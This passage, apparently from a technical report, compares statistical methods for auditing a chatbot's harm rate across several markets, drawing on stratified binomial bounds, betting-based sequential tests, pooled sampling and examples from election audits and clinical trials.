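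Ranking by an approximate upper confidence limit, which accounts for uncertainty as well as the estimate, may be better, however. According to *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019), Kabaila and Lloyd showed that this ranking is the most efficient in large samples. But *Letter to the Editor* (2012) notes that the limits at different confidence levels may no longer nest, so a 99% upper bound can fall below the 95% one.

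The choice of ranking doesn't matter for clean samples, because any sensible ranking puts them lowest. Wendell and Schmee's bound is then the smallest that any valid method can report from samples of fixed size. If a method reported a smaller bound, some split with a harm rate above that bound would still produce clean samples more than 5% of the time, and the method would be wrong each time.

### Why the search becomes infeasible

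The greedy algorithm relies on a sum with one term per stratum, but Wendell and Schmee's probability is a sum over many possible samples and does not separate by stratum. They showed graphically that this probability is not convex in the stratum counts. A search that repeatedly moves to a slightly worse split can therefore stop at a local maximum.

Checking every split avoids the problem but takes too long. Suppose four strata of 100 items contain 107 violations, and the auditor has sampled 25 items from each stratum and found 20 violations in total. The violations can be divided among the strata in more than 200,000 ways, and for each one the test adds up the probabilities of more than 10,000 possible samples. Testing a single hypothesised total therefore requires over two billion terms, and finding a bound means testing several totals.

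Wendell and Schmee's alternative was to start a numerical search from several random points. The search can miss the worst split and report a p-value that is too low. Zhaohui Li shows how this can break the guarantee in a related problem, a machine that works only if both of its parts work. One part passes all six of its tests and the other passes all eight. The correct 90% lower limit on the machine's reliability is then 0.681, but an incomplete search might stop at 0.7225. If the first part actually worked 80% of the time and the second 90%, the machine's true reliability would be 0.72. The parts would still pass all their tests 11.3% of the time, and the reported limit would be too high each time. The procedure's actual confidence level would therefore be at most 88.7%, not the stated 90%.

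The same paper's remedy is to divide the possible parameter values into boxes, calculate a limit on the tail probability that holds across the whole of each box, and discard a box only when that limit is enough to prove the box irrelevant. The auditor can stop at any time and report a conservative bound. On four problems with one or two parts, the slowest run took 0.28 seconds. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for an audit with ten markets, and Zhaohui Li calls dimension the main unresolved computational constraint.

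When the samples contain no violations, the search is easy for any number of strata. Zero is the lowest possible estimate, so the tail contains only one result, and its probability is the product of (1−π_s)^n_s over the strata. The greedy algorithm finds the split that maximises this product. Under proportional sampling, the estimate depends only on the total number of violations, and an exact formula from *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) replaces the search even when there are violations.

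An auditor who plans to certify only if every sample is clean can therefore use Wendell and Schmee's test with any number of markets. The auditor must choose the test before drawing the samples, since taking the lower of two p-values afterwards can raise the error rate above α.

### The three bounds compared

Stark coded all three methods in *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* and reproduced several of Wendell and Schmee's published results. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the number of violations in the whole population.

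| Stratum sizes | Sample sizes | Violations found | Wendell–Schmee | Fisher | Wright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 100 | 50 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 10 | 16 | 23 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 100 / 50 | 2 / 1 | 599 | 701 | 876 |
| 3,000 / 2,000 / 1,000 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 298 | 499 | 643 |
| 5,000 / 3,000 / 2,000 | 75 / 50 / 25 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 471 | 716 | 1,133 |
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 25 / 25 / 25 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 61 | 67 | 86 |
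| 100 / 100 | 30 / 30 | 15 / 0 | 68 | 68 | 74 |
| 100 / 100 | 30 / 30 | 20 / 0 | 85 | 83 | 89 |
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 25 / 25 / 25 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 105 | 102 | 118 |
| 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 20 / 0 / 0 / 0 | unfinished after a week | 107 | 131 |

Fisher's function does badly in the first four rows, where violations are few and no stratum stands out, as is normal in a low-harm audit. With so few violations, Wendell and Schmee's p-value is close to the plain product of the stratum p-values, and often equal to it, so Fisher's chi-square comparison raises the p-value with almost no benefit. In another example, with three strata and three violations in 150 items, Wendell and Schmee's p-value is 0.028 and Fisher's is 0.256.

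Fisher's function does better when the strata differ greatly. In the row with 20 violations in one sample and none in the other, Wendell and Schmee's bound is the same as if the auditor had found 10 in each, because the estimate is the same. Their worst split puts 43 violations in the first stratum and 42 in the second. But if 42 of the second stratum's 100 items were violations, a sample of 30 with no violations would occur about once in a billion draws. Fisher's function uses the second stratum's own p-value, which rules out that split, so its worst split has 79 violations in the first stratum and 4 in the second. An AI audit might produce results like these if one market had a broken content filter, but the harm rate would then probably be too high to certify by any method.

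Stark's populations are small, and the bounds imply violation rates of several percent or more. The formulas for clean samples show how the methods compare at the scale of the chatbot. These are the 95% upper bounds on its harm rate after 3,000 clean outputs:

| Outputs from A / B / C / D | Wendell–Schmee | Fisher | Wright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 / 750 / 300 / 150 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.58% |
| 750 / 750 / 750 / 750 | 0.24% | 0.62% | 0.58% |

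With equal samples, Wright's bound is slightly lower than Fisher's. Fisher's worst split again puts every violation in A, but the chi-square comparison still uses the threshold for four strata, so A's violation rate could be as high as 1.03%. Wright's method limits A's rate to 0.58%, and the other three markets have too little traffic to raise its overall bound to Fisher's.

All three bounds are far below the 2.2% that a one-sided Hoeffding bound gives for the 3,000 proportionally sampled outputs. *CleanScore* warns that its Hoeffding bounds can be too wide to be useful.

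Fisher's 95% bound had 99.9% coverage in Stark's simulation, which is further evidence that it is conservative. A single population can't establish how conservative the method is in general, because the 95% guarantee has to hold for the least favourable population. For the chatbot, with proportional sampling and the minimum of about 7,750 outputs, Fisher's function gives a certificate only if the sample is clean. A chatbot exactly at the 0.1% limit would produce a clean sample at most 0.04% of the time, so the worst-case error rate is more than a hundred times lower than the 5% allowed. Wendell and Schmee's test needs only 2,995 outputs because its worst-case error rate is almost 5%.

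### Evidence from stratified experiments

Li and colleagues studied the same trade-off in medical trials, where researchers randomly assign patients within each stratum to treatment or control. The treated patients and the controls are then each a random sample of the stratum, so an exact bound can limit how many patients would have recovered if all had been treated, or if none had. The difference between the two gives an interval for the treatment's average effect.

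They simulated 100 trials in each of 12 scenarios with two or three strata. Wendell and Schmee's method gave narrower intervals than Fisher's function in 11 scenarios, with average widths such as 0.57 against 0.67. The exception had strongly opposite effects in its two strata, which fits the pattern in Stark's examples. Wendell and Schmee's intervals contained the true effect in every simulated trial, so they were also conservative in this setting, partly because the researchers had to adjust for bounding two groups. Coverage of the usual normal approximation fell as low as 56% at a nominal 95%.

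The researchers also compared two ways of using permutation tests, which recalculate the result under many random reassignments of patients. One tested the overall effect directly, and the other tested each stratum separately and combined the p-values with Fisher's function. The direct test gave narrower intervals in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and the exception was the same trial as before. The loss of precision from combining separate p-values is therefore not specific to Wendell and Schmee's statistic.

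Fisher's function is also not always the best way to combine p-values across strata. Tippett's function gave narrower intervals in three of 15 scenarios, all involving two strata with effects in opposite directions. None of the other functions tried did better than Fisher's in any scenario.

The main argument for Fisher's function is still that it is fast to compute. Intervals based on it took at most 0.05 seconds in any scenario. Wendell and Schmee's method took up to 13 seconds with two strata and between one and five minutes with three. On a second set of trials with three to five strata, it did not finish within 30 minutes. Li and colleagues put the method's practical limit at about three strata and 100 patients.

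The difference in width can change a conclusion. The researchers reanalysed a trial of 102 patients in two strata that tested vedolizumab, a drug for chronic inflammation after bowel surgery. Fisher's function gave a 95% interval of −1 to 41 percentage points for the drug's effect on the remission rate, which includes zero. Wendell and Schmee's method gave 4 to 39 points on the same data, which excludes zero.

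## The case for sampling in sequence and multiplying the evidence

In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Spertus and colleagues let the auditor check the evidence after every output and stop as soon as it is strong enough. They also multiply the evidence instead of combining it with Fisher's function, so an audit of ten markets can need as few clean outputs as an audit of a single log. But the auditor must decide beforehand how heavily a violation will count, and a poor choice can make the audit very long or impossible to pass.

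### Why repeating a fixed-sample test fails

With a single log and a limit of 0.1%, the ordinary test certifies a chatbot after 2,995 clean outputs. Suppose the auditor finds a violation and extends the sample to 4,740 outputs, where the same test allows one violation, and then to about 6,290, where it allows two. Each test alone would wrongly certify a chatbot exactly at the limit 5% of the time, but with all three, that chatbot passes at least one 9.4% of the time. If the auditor keeps extending the sample, that figure approaches 100%.

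*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a paper on testing whether vision models understand price charts, notes that people who evaluate AI models pay for each query and routinely stop early because of budget limits or interim results. A fixed-sample test is not valid if the data influence when it stops.

### A bet against one stratum

The alternative is to treat the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The auditor scores a clean output 1 and a violation 0, so the average score in stratum s is η = 1 − π_s. Claiming that the stratum's violation rate is at least π_s then means claiming that its average score is at most η.

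A gambler starts with $1 and bets against this claim. Before each draw, the gambler chooses a bet λ, and an output with score X then multiplies the gambler's fortune by

1 + λ(X − η)

A clean output multiplies the fortune by 1 + λπ_s, a small gain. A violation multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − π_s), a much larger loss. If the violation rate is exactly π_s, the average factor is 1. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. The bet λ can't be negative, because the gambler would then profit from violations, and it can't exceed 1/η, because a violation would then leave the gambler in debt. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed this way of testing an average in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

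The gambler's fortune is a test supermartingale, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected next value no higher than its current one. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Ek, Stark and colleagues (2024) explain this with the same gambler in *Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections*. At α = 5%, the target is $20. Suppose many gamblers play and each stops on reaching it. Their average fortune can't exceed the $1 they started with, so at most one in twenty can reach $20.

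Ville's inequality permits optional stopping because it bounds the probability that the fortune ever reaches $20. The auditor can check the fortune after every output, stop at $20, or pause and draw more outputs next month, and the error rate stays at or below 5%. At any moment, the reciprocal of the highest fortune so far is a valid p-value. The fortune is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The tests in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* use e-values to allow optional stopping.

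If the auditor samples without replacement, η changes slightly with each draw. It becomes the average score that the remaining outputs would have if the claim were true.

### Multiplying across strata

A split of violations implies one claim about each market. For the four-market chatbot, the auditor plays four games against a given split and multiplies the four fortunes, as if one gambler carried all the winnings from game to game. Because the samples from different markets are independent, the next factor still averages at most 1, whatever has happened in the other markets. The product is therefore also a test supermartingale, and the auditor can compare it directly with 1/α instead of using Fisher's chi-square comparison, which becomes more demanding with every added stratum.

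*Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) multiplies test supermartingales across separate seats in the same way. If the games depended on one another, the auditor would need a different method, such as the weighted combinations in *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023). In that paper's experiments, the researchers updated the weights only every 25 ballots, which did not affect the error guarantee. People reviewing a chatbot's outputs could likewise work in batches.

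The auditor keeps a separate product for every split and certifies once every product has reached 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. A split is rejected when its product reaches 20, and it stays rejected even if the product later falls. If the harm rate is r or more, the claims in at least one split are all true, and that split's product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

### Betting everything and betting half

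We can write the bet as λ = c/η, where c is the fraction of the fortune lost when a violation occurs. A violation then multiplies the fortune by 1 − c, and a clean output multiplies it by 1 + cπ_s/(1 − π_s). Suppose the auditor samples in proportion to traffic, taking 12 of every 20 outputs from market A, five from B, two from C and one from D.

If the auditor bets everything, c is 1 and each clean output multiplies the fortune by 1/(1 − π_s). After n clean outputs, the fortune is the reciprocal of the product of (1 − π_s)^n_s over the markets. Under proportional sampling, the worst split has a rate of r in every market, so the smallest fortune is 1/(1 − r)^n. It reaches 1/α after the same number of clean outputs as with a single log, about 3/r at 95% confidence. For the chatbot, the auditor needs 2,995 clean outputs whether there are four markets or forty. With Fisher's function, the auditor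 needs about 7,750 for four markets.

However, a single violation reduces the fortune to zero, and later clean outputs cannot restore it. Even a chatbot with a harm rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of producing at least one violation in its first 2,995 outputs.

If the auditor bets half, a violation only halves the fortune, while a clean output multiplies it by about 1 + π_s/2. Under proportional sampling, the sum of n_sπ_s is nr for every split. The logarithm of the fortune after y violations is therefore about nr/2 − y ln 2, however the split divides the violations. It reaches ln 20 when

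n ≈ (2 ln 20 + 2y ln 2)/r ≈ (6 + 1.4y)/r

For the chatbot, this means about 5,990 outputs if all are clean, 7,370 with one violation and 8,760 with two. The number of markets again makes almost no difference. Other fractions give the following figures for r = 0.1%:

| Fraction of the fortune at stake | Outputs needed if all are clean | Additional outputs for each violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 29,900 | about 1,050 |
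| 50% | about 5,990 | about 1,390 |
| 90% | about 3,330 | about 2,560 |
| 100% | 2,995 | no recovery possible |

The best fraction to bet depends on the true harm rate, p. On average, each output adds about cr + p ln(1 − c) to the logarithm of the fortune, which is largest when c = 1 − p/r. Bets that maximise this growth are called Kelly bets, after a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. If the chatbot's harm rate is a tenth of the limit, the best fraction is 90%, and the audit takes about 4,500 outputs on average. At half the limit, the best fraction is 50%, and the average rises to about 19,500 outputs.

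### Adapting the bets and the order of sampling

The auditor doesn't know p but can estimate it as the audit proceeds. The factor 1 + λ(X − η) averages at most 1 for any permitted λ, so the auditor may use everything seen so far to choose the bet, provided the bet is set before the next draw. The auditor can likewise use past results to choose the next market.

Both choices can also depend on the split. Suppose market D has a true violation rate of 1%, which contributes only 0.05% to the overall harm rate. A split that puts all the violations in A assigns D a rate of zero. The best bet in D against that split is zero, because with any larger bet, clean outputs leave the fortune unchanged and violations reduce it. A split that puts all the violations in D gives it a rate of 2%, and the best bet against that is half the fortune. An auditor who makes the same bet against both splits is therefore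 making the wrong bet against at least one of them.

Changing the order of sampling for each split is less useful. The auditor must draw as many outputs from each market as the split that needs the most there, so the total can be up to S times the number that any one split requires. In simulations by Spertus and colleagues, this led to unnecessarily large samples. They generally did better with one order for all splits, either rotating through the strata or using a greedy rule that draws from the stratum where they expected the fastest progress against the split that is currently hardest to reject. As long as the chatbot's samples are clean, the greedy rule would draw from the market with the smallest sample relative to its traffic, so sampling would again be roughly proportional to traffic.

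Spertus and Stark tried a simpler adaptive rule, which stops sampling a stratum once the data there suggest that the claim against it is true. The rule cut the workload by up to 74%, but savings that large came only with one family of bets that performed badly under proportional sampling. With the best bets, it cut the average workload by about 2%. It also sometimes stopped sampling a stratum too early, which stalled the audit.

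Under proportional sampling, that weaker family of bets did worse with multiplication than with Fisher's function. In one scenario, multiplication needed an average of 1,037 ballots, compared with 547 for Fisher's function. Because a p-value can't exceed 1, one bad stratum can weaken Fisher's sum only so much, but it can keep shrinking a product. Spertus and Stark therefore preferred Fisher's function when the sampling order doesn't depend on the data, although multiplication did better under both sampling rules with their other bets.

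### The Kalamazoo ballots

The best-known comparison on real data uses the 2018 pilot audit in Kalamazoo, Michigan. Auditors drew eight of 5,294 ballots that had individual machine records and found no errors. They drew another 32 from 22,372 ballots without such records, and 23 of those showed votes for the reported winner, Gretchen Whitmer. These are the measured risks that Spertus and Stark report for the same 40 ballots:

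| Method | Measured risk |
|---|---|
| SUITE | 3.7% |
| Improved sequential tests, Fisher's function | 2.2% |
| Improved sequential tests, multiplication | 0.3% |
| Empirical Bernstein bets, Fisher's function | 29.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein bets, multiplication | 8.4% |

Better tests within the strata lowered the risk from 3.7% to 2.2%, and multiplying instead of using Fisher's function lowered it further to 0.3%, so most of the gain came from multiplying. But the empirical Bernstein bets, which are also valid, gave a higher risk than SUITE with either way of combining the strata. In a later table in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, Stark puts their risk at 42% with multiplication and 35% with Fisher's function. Valid methods have produced figures from 0.3% to 42% on 40 ballots. The researchers made these comparisons years after the pilot, so the figures show how efficient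 each method is on one dataset, and the lowest is not the result of the audit.

Stark also proposes ONEAudit, which avoids stratifying. When a ballot has no machine record, the auditor substitutes the average reported vote of its group. This leaves the total error in the margin unchanged, so one random sample of all ballots can test the outcome. On the Kalamazoo ballots, the measured risk averaged 2.0% over 100,000 random orderings. Stark warns that this calculation is only an illustration, because it treats a stratified sample as a simple random one. A similar method might work for a chatbot if the company could disclose only the number of outputs its classifier had flagged in each market.

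In *Dice, but don't slice*, Spertus, Glazer and Stark (2025) then tested whether stratifying would improve ONEAudit. They simulated 16 elections with 20,000 ballot cards each and used the best possible bets for both designs. Stratifying increased the expected sample size in every election, by about 25% on average. When the reported totals are accurate, the average error is the same in every group, so dividing the cards into strata doesn't separate high values from low ones.

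### The 2026 simulations

The March 2026 revision compares the smallest product over all splits with Wright's approach adapted to sequential sampling, which adds up separate bounds for each stratum. Spertus and colleagues left out Wright's correction for bounding several strata at once, to give his approach an advantage.

In the first set of simulations, each election had two strata of 200 ballots, and the machine records contained no errors. The winner's overall share of the vote ranged from 51% to 75%, and the share was either the same in both strata or differed by 50 percentage points. Multiplying the evidence generally required far fewer ballots than adding bounds. The exception was a test that rotated through the strata and used the same bets for every split, which lost most of the method's flexibility.

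Each population in the second set had two strata of 2,100 ballots, and auditors could see only the votes on the ballots they drew. The winner's overall share ranged from 51% to 74%. The researchers ran 1,000 audits of each population at α = 5%, stopping at 4,000 ballots. Multiplication again nearly always needed fewer ballots than adding bounds with the same bets, except with the family of bets that ignored the split.

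An election without errors resembles a chatbot whose samples are all clean. The second set has yes-or-no data, as a harm audit does, but each answer makes up about half of it, whereas 99.9% of a chatbot's outputs may be clean. Neither set includes rare violations or more than two strata, so the figures for the chatbot come from the algebra.

### Computing with many strata

The smallest product is hard to find when the bets vary freely with the split. According to the same paper, checking every split is feasible with up to about three strata of 1,000 items each. With two strata, the auditor can divide the range of splits into bands and use one set of bets in each band. In the simulations without errors, the average sample was 400 ballots (the cap) with one band, 57 with 100 bands and 55 with 500. The computation took 20 seconds with 100 bands and 99 seconds with 500.

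If the bets don't depend on the split, the smallest product lies at a corner of the set of splits. The number of corners can grow very quickly, and the paper puts the practical limit at about 16 strata. But when the harm limit r is smaller than every market's traffic share, the only corners are the splits that put all the violations in one market, so an audit of forty markets has forty corners to check. With a constant λ of one half, certifying the chatbot takes about 6,020 clean outputs, compared with 5,990 when the bet adjusts to the split.

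Such bets can fail in some problems. In an example in the paper's appendix, the true average is above the limit, but an auditor who alternates between two strata and never changes the bet can't reject the hypothesis, however many items they draw. Bets of the form c/η are another way to handle more than 16 strata. If c and the order of sampling don't depend on the split, the logarithm of the product is convex, and standard numerical methods can find its minimum for any number of strata.

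In the largest example, Spertus and Stark simulated audits of California's 2020 presidential vote, with the 58 counties as strata. Computing the p-value took 3.5 seconds, and 91% of the audits confirmed the outcome with 70,580 ballots. Spertus and Stark used Fisher's function here because multiplication worked poorly with the bets that made the calculation fast.

### How much depends on the bets

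The main objection to the method is that its performance depends on a betting strategy the auditor chooses before knowing the harm rate. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) calls this strategy the key influence on how well these methods perform. A bad bet can prevent a safe chatbot from getting a certificate, though it doesn't raise the error rate.

Spertus (2023), in *COBRA*, simulated elections with 20,000 ballots to measure how many more ballots an audit needs when the auditor guesses the error rate badly. In one scenario, 1% of the machine records contained the most serious kind of error, but the auditor had assumed 0.01%. Fixed bets based on that assumption needed 13,654 ballots on average, compared with 526 for the best bets. Bets that adapted to the data needed 1,581, and bets spread over a range of possible error rates needed 888. The bets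 from *COBRA* later did badly in a different setting. For San Francisco's 2024 mayoral race, Spertus, Glazer and Stark estimated that ONEAudit would need 211 cards with those bets and 111 with bets tuned to the reported results.

The 2026 paper's default rule for choosing c would also work poorly for a chatbot. It sets c to the average score so far minus the standard deviation, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. With violations this rare, the average is close to 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.02, so c is nearly always 0.9, which means betting 90% of the fortune. For a chatbot whose violation rate is half the limit, the fortune then tends to shrink, and about half of audits would never end in a certificate, however long they continued.

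An auditor can reduce the risk by splitting the initial $1 between two strategies, for example 50 cents for betting everything and 50 cents for betting half. The combined fortune is still a test supermartingale. The audit of the chatbot would then need about 3,530 clean outputs, or 8,760 with one violation. These totals are somewhat higher than the 2,995 and 7,370 that the better strategy would need in each case, but a single violation no longer ends the audit.

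The auditor can't get the lower figures by choosing whichever strategy worked after seeing the data, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would pass at least one of the two tests 8.9% of the time. The written audit plan therefore has to specify the bets, or the rule for updating them, before the auditor draws the first output.

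## The case for one pooled sample of all traffic

An auditor who wants only the overall harm rate can treat all traffic as one stream and run a single test at the full α, with no search over splits. Hait recommends this as the default when nobody needs figures for individual strata. A stratified sample can often be analysed the same way. If the auditor sampled each stratum in proportion to its traffic, the ordinary binomial test on the total count is valid, by a theorem from 1956.

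### One stream, one error budget

The auditor can sample the chatbot's four markets as one stream even if they keep separate logs. For each draw, the auditor picks a market with probability equal to its share of traffic, then picks an output at random from that market's log. The probability that a draw is a violation then equals the overall harm rate, however the violations are split among the markets, so 2,995 clean outputs again certify a rate below 0.1%.

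The random choice of market matters if the auditor checks the evidence after every output. Suppose the auditor worked through the markets one at a time, starting with a clean one, and placed the same bet throughout. The gambler's fortune could then reach $20 before the auditor had drawn any outputs from the market with the violations.

Hait compares this design with one that computes a separate interval for each stratum and adds them up. Suppose there are S strata with equal traffic, and the half-width of an interval after m outputs is c(α)/√m, where c(α) grows as the permitted error α shrinks. The pooled sample of n outputs gives a half-width of c(α)/√n. In the stratified design, each stratum gets n/S outputs and an error allowance of α/S, so the weighted sum of the half-widths is

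c(α/S) × √(S/n)

This is at least √S times the pooled half-width. Halving the width of such an interval takes four times as many outputs, so the stratified design needs at least S times as many outputs for the same precision. When all the samples are clean, the bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the stratified width is at least S times the pooled width, as with Wright's bound for the chatbot.

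The √S penalty applies only when separate intervals are added together. The union-of-intersections test of Spertus and colleagues maximises a combined p-value and never computes separate intervals, so the penalty does not apply to it. Hait calls this test potentially much more efficient when only the overall average matters.

### The PromptEval replay

Hait measured the penalty on PromptEval, a public dataset of 15 language models' answers to the 14,042 questions of the MMLU benchmark under 100 differently worded prompts. The 57 MMLU subjects were the strata. Hait repeatedly simulated an evaluation comparing the two best models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, on the same randomly drawn questions. Each evaluation stopped when a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero.

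One design kept a separate interval for each subject and added the intervals together, and the other pooled all the comparisons. The table shows the median number of comparisons each design needed under three ways of weighting the subjects. For the design that added intervals, it shows the result from the best of the six sampling rules Hait tried.

| Weighting of subjects | 57 added intervals | One pooled interval |
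|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30,385 | 305 |
| By number of questions | 23,985 | 305 |
| Double weight for science and mathematics | 27,585 | 305 |

The ratio of about 100 to 1 under equal weighting is close to what the symmetric calculation predicts. The 57 strata account for a factor of 57, and the stricter error allowance for each interval roughly doubles that. The best sampling rule for the added intervals needed 6% to 27% fewer comparisons than equal sampling.

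The replay doesn't compare the pooled test with a union-of-intersections test, and Hait calls doing so an important next step. Hait also calculated that, with equal weighting, any valid one-sided test certain to reach the right conclusion must average at least 117 comparisons, however it samples the subjects. The one-sided version of the pooled test averaged 227, so a better method, whether a union-of-intersections test or another, could at most roughly halve the number of comparisons.

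Auditors shouldn't expect pooling to cut the sample for a harm audit by 99%. That reduction came from a comparison of two models that differed by about ten percentage points, with 57 strata. For the chatbot's four markets, if the sample contains no violations, pooling takes 2,995 outputs and Wright's method takes 17,400, a reduction of 83%.

### Why a proportional sample can be pooled

Many auditors fix each market's sample size in advance, for example at 1,800, 750, 300 and 150. The count of violations is then no longer exactly binomial, because the chance that an output is a violation may differ between markets. But the average chance over the 3,000 draws is still the harm rate, because each market's share of the sample, n_s/n, equals its share of traffic, w_s.

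In *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (1956), Hoeffding worked out how such a count can behave when the chances differ but their average is fixed. (This is a different result from the 1963 inequality behind the wide bounds in earlier sections.) Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, state the part an auditor needs. Let Y be the number of violations in n independent draws whose chances average r, and let B be a binomial count with the same n and a constant chance r. Then

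P(Y ≤ y) ≤ P(B ≤ y) whenever y ≤ nr − 1

A low count is therefore likeliest when every stratum has the same rate. Tang and Tang's formula for the variance helps explain this. If p_i is the chance on draw i, the variance of Y is

nr(1 − r) − Σ (p_i − r)²

If the draws have unequal chances of being harmful, the count of harmful outputs varies less than it would if every draw had the average chance, so counts far below the average are rarer. For a clean sample, the theorem reduces to the fact that numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are all equal. Here the numbers are the chances 1 − p_i that each draw is clean.

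The theorem also covers samples that contain violations. Suppose the auditor draws 4,760 outputs in proportion to traffic and tolerates one violation. If the harm rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance of finding at most one violation is 4.93% when violations are evenly spread, 4.92% when they are all in A, and 4.78% when they are all in D. The binomial formula gives 4.93%, the largest of these figures, so it is valid for every split.

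The condition y ≤ nr − 1 does not restrict the audit. Wiklund (2023), in *Another look at binomial and related distributions*, shows that a binomial count falls at or below its mean at least a quarter of the time, provided the mean is no more than n − 1. If y were above nr − 1, the p-value would therefore be at least 25%, and the auditor could not certify anyway. Low counts are even less likely when the harm rate is above r, so the test is valid for the whole hypothesis.

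Mattner and Tasto (2014) show in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* that the ordinary binomial upper confidence limit also remains valid for unequal rates at any confidence level of 75% or more, except when all the outputs but one are violations. Both they and Bancal and Sekatski prove that this limit is the Buehler limit for the total count. It is still valid when outputs are drawn without replacement, because the count is then distributed as a sum of independent trials with unequal chances, a result that Mattner and Tasto credit to Vatutin and Mikhailov.

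Lower limits do not carry over exactly. Several papers claimed that they did, and Mattner and Tasto trace the mistake to an unclear remark by Hoeffding. After a single violation, a nominal 95% lower limit can have a true confidence level of about 94.87%. The difference is tiny, but a regulator trying to prove that a harm rate exceeds some figure should use the corrected formula.

For a proportional sample, pooling gives the same answer as searching for the worst split, provided the search uses the total count. The worst split is the even one, and its p-value is the ordinary binomial p-value, which the Wendell–Schmee test also gives. The 3/r rule still holds, with a p-value just under 0.05 for 3,000 clean outputs. Fisher's function gave 0.65 for the same four samples because it combined four separate p-values, so the loss came from combining them and not from stratified sampling.

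An auditor can still give a separate figure for a small market. The proportional sample contains 150 outputs from D. If the auditor checked another 149 and all 299 were clean, that would be enough to show that D's violation rate is below 1%. The plan would have to exclude the extra outputs from the pooled test. The whole audit would take 3,149 outputs, although each of the two statements would have its own 5% error rate.

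### When the auditor can't pool

An auditor can still pool samples from separate logs, even if a law forbids moving chats out of a country, because the auditor needs only the number of violations in a sample of the right size from each log. Pooling becomes difficult when someone else sets the sample sizes, as in California, where each county must audit independently. The samples will then rarely be proportional to traffic.

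The auditor also needs to know the traffic shares before setting the sample sizes. If market C deletes its chats after two weeks, the auditor must draw the first half of C's sample before knowing how much traffic the four markets will have that month. If C turns out busier than expected, its sample will be too small for its share of traffic, and Hoeffding's theorem will no longer apply. The theorem also requires exact proportions, so with the chatbot's traffic shares, the total sample size has to be a multiple of 20.

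Pooling is impossible when strata need different tests, as in the Michigan pilot audits, because the evidence can't go into a single count of errors. An AI company might have a similar problem if its classifier had labelled every output on one product but none on another. The auditor would then have to combine the separate results with Fisher's function or by multiplying them.

### Reweighting an unequal sample

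If the auditor sampled some markets too heavily, importance weights can restore the balance. Let q_s be the probability that a draw comes from stratum s. A violation from that stratum then counts as w_s/q_s violations instead of one, and a clean output counts as zero. The average score is

Σ q_s × (w_s/q_s) × π_s = Σ w_s π_s

which is again the harm rate. If each draw is equally likely to come from any of the four markets, the weights are 2.4 for A, 1 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for D. The auditor must have recorded the probabilities, and every market with traffic must have had some chance of selection.

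The largest weight limits what the sample can establish. Even if every sampled output is clean, all the violations might be in A, in which case each draw would find one with probability r/2.4. The auditor therefore needs 2.4 times as many clean outputs as before, about 7,190, and no choice of test can reduce that number under this sampling plan.

Unequal sampling can be worthwhile when some strata are much more variable than others. In a simulation with four strata, Hait sampled the variable ones more heavily, with a largest weight of 1.54, and the median number of comparisons per evaluation fell from 965 to 765. On the PromptEval data, where the largest weights were between 1.8 and 1.9, the same strategy raised the median from 305 to 405, because Hait's intervals have to allow for the largest possible score.

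Weights also help when the traffic mix is uncertain. An auditor might list three plausible mixes for next month, draw one sample, and reweight it three ways. If the harm rate is below r for all three mixes, it is also below r for any blend of them. Each of the three tests can use the full α, for the same reason that each split's test can. On PromptEval, confirming that Llama was ahead under all three weightings took a median of 285 comparisons, compared with 185 to 205 for a single weighting. However, the sampling plan that needed 285 relied on knowledge of the full dataset, which a real auditor would not have.

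All these calculations assume that the auditor picked the market at random for each draw. If the sample sizes were fixed and unequal, the weighted average is still a fair estimate of the harm rate, but an exact test again requires searching over splits.

### Weighted averages and normal intervals

Survey textbooks instead treat the weighted estimate, Σ w_s y_s/n_s, as approximately normal, with a standard error of

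√( Σ w_s² p_s(1 − p_s)/n_s )

where p_s is the share of violations in the sample from stratum s. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, or slightly more with Student's t-distribution. Standard survey software does the calculation for any number of strata and any sample sizes, and the interval is usually shorter than an exact one.

The textbooks also give a rule for dividing the sample, Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's sample size proportional to w_s σ_s, where σ_s is the standard deviation of a single output, √(π_s(1 − π_s)). Suppose market D has a violation rate of 1% and the other three have 0.01%. Neyman allocation gives D 34% of the sample, compared with 5% under proportional sampling, and needs little more than a third as many outputs to reach the same standard error.

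But an auditor doesn't know these rates in advance. If a pilot sample from market C contains no violations, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns C no further outputs. Neyman allocation also minimises the variance of the estimate, which is a different goal from finishing an audit quickly. When Hait weighted the PromptEval subjects by their number of questions and added up the intervals, Neyman allocation took a median of 32,585 comparisons, against 25,485 for proportional sampling.

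More seriously, the normal approximation is poor when violations are rare, and larger samples improve it only slowly. In the t-test example from Spertus and colleagues, the test rejects a true hypothesis when the sample contains none of the rare zeros. Drawing 150 values from each stratum instead of 50 cuts the chance of such a sample from 37% to 4.9%, but the test then also rejects when the sample contains exactly one zero. Its error rate is therefore about 20%, four times the stated 5%.

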